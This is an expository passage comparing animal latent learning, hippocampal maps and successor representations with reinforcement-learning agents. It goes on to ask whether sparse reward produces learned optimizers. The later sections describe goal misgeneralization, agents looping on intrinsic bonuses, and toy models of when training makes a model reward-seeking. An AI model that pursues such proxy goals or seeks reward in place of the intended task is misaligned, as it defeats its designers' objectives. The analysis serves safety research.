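Tolman and colleagues had predicted that more training would lead more rats to take the shortcut, but the third row shows no sign of this. Still, avoiding the shortcut doesn't show that an animal lacks a map. When Wilson and Wilson kept a light at the goal, 20% of people took the direct path. Duvelle and Grieves point out that these people were no better at pointing to the goal afterwards than those in the groups that rarely took the direct path. People evidently knew where the goal was but didn't use that knowledge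 to choose a path.

Training can also change which kind of knowledge an animal relies on. In 1996 Mark Packard and James McGaugh trained rats to fetch food from one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always from the same starting point, then tested them from the opposite side. After eight days, most rats went to the place where the food had been. After sixteen days, most repeated the turn they had practised, which took them to the wrong arm. When Packard and McGaugh temporarily inactivated the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits, the rats again went to where the food had been. The rats had therefore kept their knowledge of the place, but further rewarded training on this simple task had led them to act on habit instead.

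### Place cells and replay

Stronger evidence for maps comes from a brain structure called the hippocampus. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some of its neurons fire mainly when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Researchers can tell where the animal is by recording from enough of these place cells, much as they can use a probe to find an agent's position in a network's activations. This firing pattern forms within minutes as a rat explores a new place, whether or not food is there.

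Reward still influences what the hippocampus represents, just as it influences MERLIN's memory. In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* (2025), mice ran along a 450-centimetre virtual track with a hidden 50-centimetre reward zone. When the researchers moved the zone, some neurons kept firing at the same place on the track, while others shifted their firing with the reward.

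When a rat pauses or sleeps, its place cells often fire in a rapid sequence, called replay, that corresponds to a path through the maze. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found that the sequence before a rat set off toward a remembered goal often matched the route it was about to take, even if it had not made that journey before. If such sequences guide the choice of route, they would be a form of decision-time planning.

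Other results fit that interpretation less well. In 2021 Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that replay did not predict a rat's next choice in a maze where the goal kept changing. It mostly represented places where the rat had found reward earlier or that it had not visited recently. Such replay might instead keep memories from fading, or update the values of places while the animal rests. Updating values this way would be a kind of background planning, which Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw developed into a detailed theory in 2018. Replay is therefore good evidence that animals store sequences of places, but weaker evidence that they compare possible routes before acting.

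### A map that is less than a model

The rats in the latent learning experiments may not have needed a full world model. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed a simpler kind of map, the successor representation. For each place s, it stores how often the animal can expect to be in every other place s′, counting later visits less:

M(s, s′) = E[1(s₀ = s′) + γ · 1(s₁ = s′) + γ² · 1(s₂ = s′) + …].

Here s₀ is the starting place s, s₁ is the place one step later, γ is the discount, and 1(…) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. After each step from s to a next place n, the animal can adjust the table by

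α · [1(s = s′) + γM(n, s′) − M(s, s′)],

where α is the step size. This update contains no reward, so an animal can learn the table while exploring an empty maze. If R(s′) is the reward at s′, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′).

When food appears at the end of the maze, one entry of R changes, and the values of all the places that lead there change with it. The animal can then choose the turn with the highest value. This would explain the sudden improvement on day 12 without assuming that the animal searches through possible routes.

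But the table contains the long-run results of the animal's usual behaviour, not the result of each action separately. For example, suppose a maze has two entrances. The left one leads through the left passage to a box with 10 pellets, and the right one leads through the right passage to a box with 1. With a discount of 0.9, the left entrance is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the right entrance 0.81.

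An experimenter can now swap the food between the boxes and put the rat directly into each box to discover the change. Alternatively, the experimenter can leave the food in place and reconnect the passages, so that the left passage leads to the right box and vice versa. The rat then makes a few runs from the passages but none from the entrances. After either change, the rat should prefer the right entrance. The table gives the values that three kinds of learner would assign to the two entrances.

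| What the learner stores | After the food is swapped | After the passages are reconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Only the value of each place | 8.1 and 0.81 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| The successor representation | 0.81 and 8.1 | 8.1 and 0.81 |
| A one-step model, used for planning | 0.81 and 8.1 | 0.81 and 8.1 |

The successor representation handles new rewards but not new connections. The runs from the left passage correct the table's entries for that passage, but the entries for the left entrance still predict a visit to the left box. A planner would combine what it already knew, that the entrance leads to the passage, with what it just learned about where the passage leads. The other learners could adjust through further experience or, in principle, by replaying the old step from the entrance to the passage.

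Ida Momennejad and colleagues gave people a similar test in 2017. Participants learned two sequences of states that led to different amounts of money. They then learned that either the rewards or the connections between states had changed, without revisiting the starting states, and chose which starting state they preferred. They revised their preferences more successfully when the rewards had changed than when the connections had. Many still adjusted to new connections, which they could not have done using only a successor representation. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with a fuller model or with replay.

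Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues argued the same year that place cells encode a successor representation. On this view, a cell fires in proportion to how soon and how often the animal can expect to reach the cell's preferred place. This would explain why the region in which a cell fires tends to stretch against the direction of travel on a familiar track, since a rat running one way passes through the added stretch just before it reaches the preferred place.

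Latent learning seems to depend on how the animal explored. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) revisits an experiment that gave five groups of rats different introductions to a maze. One group had no introduction, two got used to being confined but did not explore the maze, and another spent five days on runs that ended where food would later appear. The introduction had a significant effect on later learning. A successor representation predicts such an effect because it records the consequences of the animal's habits. A one-step model would also predict it if some introductions left parts of the maze unexplored.

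The classic latent learning experiments changed only the reward, so they can't distinguish a successor representation from a model used for planning. The sunburst maze changed the connections between places, and rats usually failed to find the shortcut, as a successor representation would predict. This result is only suggestive, because even a perfect one-step model of the old maze would not include paths added after training.

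### Mice that learn before the first reward

Recent experiments record more of what animals do before they find a reward. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues let mice move freely through a branching labyrinth, where the mice made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. After only ten rewards, mice could make correct 10-bit choices, equivalent to ten left-or-right decisions in a row. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the mice learned about a thousand times as fast as mice do in standard two-option laboratory tasks. Many improved abruptly from one minute to the next.

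Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, tested mice in a rearrangeable three-dimensional labyrinth. The mice solved a complex route within a few rewards and then did well on similar problems. Computational modelling suggested that the mice did much of their learning before the first reward, while building a model of the labyrinth. This is close to Tolman's conclusion, although the evidence for their internal model comes from behaviour.

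In the same study, mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus could do all of this too, and remembered the task for weeks. They learned later than other mice, mainly because they explored less efficiently. Rapid maze learning therefore doesn't require hippocampal place cells, though they may still support maps in ordinary mice.

In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026), eight mice learned four mazes in turn. They took fewer unnecessary steps as they gained experience of each maze. The improvement was largest in the maze designed to distinguish animals that know the layout from those that simply head toward the goal. The mice worked for rewards throughout, so the result is evidence about what they learned, not about what caused the learning.

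Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice. Some mice learned tasks for reward, while others saw the same images without reward. Most of the changes in the cortex appeared in both groups, so they did not depend on reward. Only the mice that learned a task developed a signal that ramped up in anticipation of reward. The shared changes followed visual rather than spatial rules, so they reflect better perception rather than a map of what actions lead to.

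*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* also reports that mice with earlier unrewarded exposure learned a task faster. *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning* (2024) reports a similar benefit with sounds, whether the exposure came before training or between sessions. A single-layer artificial network built for comparison gained nothing from the exposure. The benefit in animals resembles that of auxiliary losses in artificial agents.

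### Scarce food over many generations

If food doesn't cause animals to build maps, something else must explain why they explore and learn without a food reward. Exploring takes energy and exposes a mouse to predators, so natural selection should have weakened the tendency to explore unless it brought some advantage. One plausible advantage is that an animal that already knows its surroundings finds scarce, scattered food and mates sooner. Evolution would then be an outer selection process that shaped how animals learn, while the learning itself takes place within each animal's life.

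Evolution and learning can both contribute to how an animal escapes predators. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* found that mice learn the shortest route to shelter while exploring, before they have met any threat. They have to learn the layout of each new place, but they don't have to learn to prefer short routes. A mouse could hardly learn that preference by trial and error in the wild, because a single failed escape may kill it. Natural selection can produce the preference instead, since mice that escaped more often left more descendants.

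There is some evidence that scarcity selects for spatial ability. In 2002 Vladimir Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton compared food-storing chickadees from Alaska and Colorado. The Alaskan birds, which face harsher winters, stored more food, found it again more efficiently and had a larger hippocampus. In the 1980s Steven Gaulin and Randall FitzGerald found that male meadow voles, which travel widely in search of mates, did better in mazes than females, but they found no such difference in related species whose males and females range over similar areas. These comparisons fit the evolutionary argument, but they concern spatial memory rather than planning, and the populations differ in other ways besides the scarcity of food or mates.

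Evolution may have favoured a general tendency to learn from experience rather than cognitive maps in particular, and maps may be one result of that tendency. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) reports that the network that best matched the mouse visual cortex had learned from unlabelled images, with a training objective that wasn't tied to any one behaviour, such as recognising predators. The researchers suggest that such a general representation could be useful for many tasks.

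Evolution also avoids the problem that stops a network from learning when it never reaches the reward. Every living animal's ancestors all reproduced, so evolution never has to start from zero successes. Small advantages also add up. In a simple model of a large asexual population, a trait that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by 4% grows from 1% of the population to 99% in about 234 generations. Reproductive success comes late in life, but it usually varies by degree, since an animal that finds slightly more food may leave slightly more offspring. In Vastola and Rajan's terms, reproductive success has some temporal sparsity but much less spatial sparsity than a maze that gives a reward only at the exit.

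The source premise therefore has to be judged separately for the two processes. Within a life, it implies that a map should form only once reward starts to shape behaviour, and the latent learning experiments count against this. An animal may find exploration rewarding in itself, much like the agents with novelty bonuses, but that reward would be frequent and would not depend on finding food.

Sparse rewards could still select for world models over generations. If populations with scarce food evolved stronger curiosity or map-building than otherwise similar populations with plentiful food, scarcity would have selected for the ability to build models. Even then, an animal's map of a particular maze would come from what it observed during its life. Designers of artificial agents do something similar when they add a prediction loss because the task reward is too sparse.

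In some artificial agents, the two processes also occur at different speeds. A recurrent network may train on thousands of mazes, then use its memory to learn the layout of a new one without changing its weights. The blind navigation agents learned the layouts of houses this way. Reward over many episodes shaped their ability to build a map, while the contents of each map came from a single episode. Evolution may have similarly shaped a rat's ability to learn a maze that holds no food. However, the agents were rewarded frequently, so their results don't show what sparse reward would produce.

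## What the evidence implies for learned optimizers

Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people pursue other goals and often choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use this as an analogy for neural networks, which might also come to pursue goals that differ from the reward that trained them. They list conditions that should make training more likely to produce a learned optimizer, a network that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. Sparse reward affects several of these conditions, though it is not on the list.

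### Conditions that favour search

The main condition is variety. Suppose a task has N versions, each needing a completely different policy, and the training algorithm has P bits of selection to spend, where one bit halves the number of policies still in the running. If training tunes the policy to particular versions, each version gets only 1/N of the effort. Training can instead build a search procedure into the agent, which then applies the whole procedure to whatever version it meets. If a search worth x bits costs f(x) bits of training, each version gets

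(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training picks the x that makes this total largest. An extra bit of search is then worth building if it costs fewer than N bits of training. At a cost of 40 bits, it would be a poor investment for 30 mazes and a good one for 50.

Reward density doesn't appear in this formula. It could affect P, since sparse reward gives the training algorithm less information to select with. But a smaller P only limits which searches training can produce, without changing which ones are worth the optimization power they require. So in this model, sparse reward can prevent training from producing a learned optimizer but can't make one more likely. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable simplifications, and it also assumes that a search works equally well in every version.

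Training on a single task can still produce search if it favours short programs. A list of every turn through one enormous maze may be longer than a program that can solve any maze, so a strong enough bias toward simplicity might produce the general solver. This is implausible for the maze of fifty squares, because fourteen moves with four options each take only 28 bits to write down. The blind navigation agent that trained in a single house likewise memorised its paths. The frequency of reward does not affect the length of either the list or the solver.

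Training also has to be able to reach a search procedure through small improvements. Sparse rewards make this harder because they give no partial credit. But the Sokoban agents earned a point for each box they pushed onto a target, so a network that could find a route for only one box probably already earned more reward by doing so.

Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to favour search, because an agent can store unfinished work and continue it on the next step. They expect a penalty on computing time to favour ready-made rules. The Sokoban network had both memory and several rounds of computation per move, and Bush and colleagues found that its plans emerged in training together with its ability to benefit from extra computation. Irreversible moves, which Hubinger and colleagues do not list, give an agent a reason to do this computation before it acts.

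Training a network to predict people may also favour search, because a network that models how people pursue goals could use the same computation to pursue its own. Language models get this kind of training in pretraining, when they learn to predict human-written text.

When designers build search into a system, they leave less for the network to learn. Sparse reward makes them more likely to do this, as they did with Go-Explore's archive. Sparse reward may in this way make learned search less likely, even in tasks that need a great deal of search.

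### Four agents that reach the same exit

Four agents could be equally good at reaching an exit and still differ in whether they search and in where their objective is.

| Agent | Does it search while acting? | Over what? | Where is its objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised route | No | Nothing | Only in the reward that trained it |
| Goal-conditioned value function | Barely: it compares the available moves | The next action | In the goal input and the learned values |
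| Built-in model and planner | Yes, with a procedure that people wrote | Sequences of actions | In the reward and value estimates that score them |
| Learned planner, such as the Sokoban network | Yes, though crudely | Routes for boxes and for the agent | In the filters that start, extend and choose between routes |

Closing a passage is a better test of which agents search than recovering a world model from their choices, which would not settle the question. The agents that use a memorised route or a value function walk into the new wall until further training corrects them. The agent with the built-in planner finds another route once its model includes the wall, and the Sokoban network can do so because it sees the walls.

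The agent with the value function might count as an optimizer under a literal reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it searches only among its next moves. Changing the goal input sends the agent somewhere else, so part of its objective is easy to find and control. The rest of its objective depends on whether the learned values are accurate.

People can read a built-in planner's search procedure and still not know what it will favour. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a tree search through a perfect model of Sokoban, in which a neural network scored the positions at the ends of the branches. The network had learned from 100 million frames played by an agent that solved close to 60% of levels. The planner's preferences therefore depended partly on what a weaker agent had been able to achieve.

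The Sokoban network is the only one of the four in which training produced the search. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a "model organism" of a learned optimizer and interpret the activity along its routes as a rough value function. The training reward deducted 0.1 for every step, so longer routes should have had lower values, but the activity doesn't reflect length at all. A network trained with frequent reward can therefore learn to plan for something other than its exact reward, though the difference here is usually harmless.

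### Goals that fit a rare reward

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the more serious version of this problem with mazes in which every door is red. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first would go to a door and the second to the furniture.

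Rare reward arguably makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose 1% of the training mazes have blue doors and the agent reaches a door in one episode in a thousand. The agent is then rewarded for reaching a blue door in only about one episode in 100,000, so early in training it has almost no evidence that colour is irrelevant.

Designers also tend to add intrinsic rewards when the task reward is rare, and an agent may learn to pursue these for their own sake. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to produce compulsive checking by giving agents a bonus at a checkpoint. Agents ignored bonuses below a certain size and solved the task normally, but they collected larger ones in an endless loop, and their success on the task fell to zero. Halving the bonus with each repetition prevented the endless loop, though the agents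 still did some checking.

One argument against this view is that frequent reward would not resolve the ambiguity between goals. If the agent also received a small reward for each step toward a door, and every door were red, seeking red things would still work perfectly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes the problem to training in which situations that separate the two goals are rare. If 1% of mazes have blue doors, an agent that seeks red still succeeds in the other 99%, so its average return is high. The paper proposes training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable result. In theory, idealised training of this kind guarantees robustness against such mistakes, but in experiments it only made them less common.

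Dense reward can also create unintended goals directly. A reward given only for a finished assembly reinforces just what the designers want, but rewards for intermediate steps reinforce other things too. In MysteryPath, where agents had to find an invisible path, small rewards for re-entering squares reduced the success rate to almost zero.

An added bonus also does not always leave a lasting goal. In *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2020), an agent had to find treasure hidden in tall grass. It could search the grass or take a small penalty to climb a mountain and see where the treasure was. At first, a bonus for situations that the agent predicted badly led it to climb the mountain and stay there. The bonus shrank as the predictions improved, and the researchers also phased it out. In all ten runs, the final agent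 climbed the mountain, looked, and went straight to the treasure.

Sparse reward seems to be a minor cause of unintended goals compared with the range of situations in training. Extra rewards added to guide learning are a more plausible danger, particularly if they are large and never phased out.

### Reward strengthens what already occurs

Reward also can't distinguish between two motives that produce the same behaviour. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* represents a policy as a set of options, each with an adjustable number that determines its probability πᵢ. On average, training changes option i's number in proportion to

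πᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the option's reward and r̄ the policy's average. If two motives earn the same reward but one starts at 10% and the other at 5%, the more common motive gets twice the push and pulls further ahead. In one simulation, a well-meaning and a harmful motive succeeded equally often during training. Runs with different initial mixtures had identical success rates, but the agents behaved differently in new situations.

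When Geodesic simulated training with small batches and large updates, chance often decided between options that started out equally likely. Sparse reward might have a similar effect, because the first few successes cause most of the early change. If so, the learned goal would be less predictable, though not necessarily worse.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post from March 2026, uses a related toy model to ask when training produces reward-seeking, meaning that a model habitually reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on that reasoning. Let p be the probability that an attempt involves such reasoning, a the expected reward of those attempts, and b the expected reward of attempts that rely on skills specific to the task. The overall expected reward is

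p · a + (1 − p) · b,

and the gradient's push toward reward-seeking is proportional to

p · (1 − p) · (a − b).

The push toward reward-seeking is zero if p is zero, however well it would work, and about 10,000 times weaker when p is one in a million than when p is one in a hundred. Meanwhile, nearly every attempt trains the task-specific skills, so b may catch up with a before reward-seeking has spread.

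If reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over to others while task-specific skills don't, every added environment strengthens reward-seeking in all of them. The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. This number is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and the relationship is roughly a power law. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of differing kinds gave a similar result.

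These results are derived from assumptions rather than measured in real models. The post's model sorts every attempt into one of two types and assumes that getting better at one doesn't help with the other. A commenter on the post also suggests that the model should account for how hard each skill is to acquire. The post doesn't vary how sparse the reward is, but its main lesson also applies to planning, because a reward can strengthen planning only if the agent sometimes succeeds when it plans.

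Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, come closer to testing this lesson. They define a thought as an action that changes only the agent's internal state and earns no reward. With a discount of γ per step, an exact update will choose a thought only if γ times the value of the resulting state exceeds the value of acting now. If acting now is worth 0.20 and γ is 0.9, the thought has to lead to a state worth more than 0.222. The policy must therefore already contain better behaviour that the thought can trigger. They also prove that the best possible policy never thinks, because thinking would take time and gain nothing.

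In one experiment, an agent on a five-by-five grid had to visit the lower right corner and then the upper left to receive a single reward of 1. Agents that started from scratch never learned this, whether or not they could use thoughts. Other agents had first learned to imitate a player that went to one corner after outputting "A" and to the other after outputting "B". These agents learned the combined task quickly when they could use the two signals as thoughts, and much more slowly when they couldn't. The sparse reward selected for a kind of thinking, but imitation supplied both the skills and the link between signal and skill. The agent used its thoughts to switch between habits without predicting any consequences, so it was not a planner.

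### Learning to learn when reward is out of sight

Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), from an AI safety company, argues that learned optimizers of another kind arise by default. The name RL² refers to an agent that has learned to run its own reinforcement-learning algorithm in its activations, so it can adapt to a new task without any change to its weights. Conjecture lists four ingredients:

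- observations that correlate with reward;
- observations that correlate with the agent's past actions;
- a memory that lasts through time;
- training on a range of tasks.

Most training setups have all four. Even a single maze becomes a range of tasks if the agent starts from random positions. An agent without internal memory can sometimes use marks it leaves in its environment as memory.

The step from learning to planning is more speculative. An ideal agent of this kind would choose an action a, given its history h, with probability

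P(a | h) = Σ P(a | ψ, h) · P(ψ | h),

where the sum runs over every world ψ the agent might be in. One way to approximate this is to imagine a few likely worlds, work out the best action in each and weigh the answers, which would resemble planning. Conjecture concedes that a network might learn heuristics for the whole sum instead, and that the evidence for learned planning was weak in 2023.

Later work on the Sokoban network strengthened the evidence for learned planning, but not the link with RL². *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) found that these agents' memory acts as a belief about which task they are in. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on navigation tasks modelled on rodent experiments. The transformer stored intermediate results in memory and retrieved them when it had to decide, a strategy that matched neither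 standard model-free learning nor model-based planning.

The first ingredient is in doubt when the agent almost never sees a reward within an episode. Zintgraf and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had 200 steps to find out whether to run forward or backward. It received no reward until it was more than five units from its starting point. The best strategy was to run one way and turn round if that was wrong. The table gives the average return.

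| Agent | Return |
|---|---|
| RL² | −0.7 |
| RL² with a novelty bonus | 477 |
| Agent told the ideal belief about its task | −3.0 |
| The same, with a novelty bonus | 824 |
| HyperX, with two exploration bonuses | 819.6 |

The third row shows that learning to infer the task was not the only obstacle. An agent with perfect beliefs about the task still failed because it never ran far enough during training to receive the reward for running. The contact problem therefore also applies to meta-learning, since an agent can't learn how to learn from reward it never receives. HyperX solved this problem with exploration bonuses, but it also trained its beliefs with a prediction loss, so its success is weak evidence that sparse reward produces such beliefs.

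Other sparse-reward tasks are easier. *MetaCURE* (2020) reports that RL² did well when a simple point-like robot had to find a goal, but failed on tasks with more complex movement. *MELD* (2020) avoids the difficulty by giving agents a dense reward during training and a sparse one only afterwards.

Reward can also be missing from most of one episode but available over several. In *RL²* (2016), agents faced the same maze for several episodes in a row, and their paths were much shorter in the second episode than in the first. Agents in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) explored a maze in the first episode and went directly to the goal in the second.

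Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, measured how much this repetition matters. Their agent crossed a small frozen lake with holes in it and earned reward only at the goal. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1, it scored 0.670 when each lake lasted for about 30 episodes, 0.254 with about three, and −0.050 with one. With 30 episodes but a short memory, it scored about zero. The agent received no bonus for exploring, so it had learned to explore because information from early episodes helped it earn reward in later ones. But it started as a pretrained language model, and it learned from recordings of random moves, which must sometimes have reached the goal because the grid was so small.

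An agent can also learn from the absence of reward, because an empty corridor shows where the goal isn't. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) trained agents on mazes that gave reward only at the goal. Their agent's memory is a small network that keeps training during the episode. The agent visited 45% of the open maze, compared with 25% and 33% for two transformer-based agents, and took about half as many steps. Turning off the memory's updates caused a large drop in success. The agent had evidently learned to keep track of where it had been, but a rule of avoiding familiar places would explain this just as well as a search through possible routes would.
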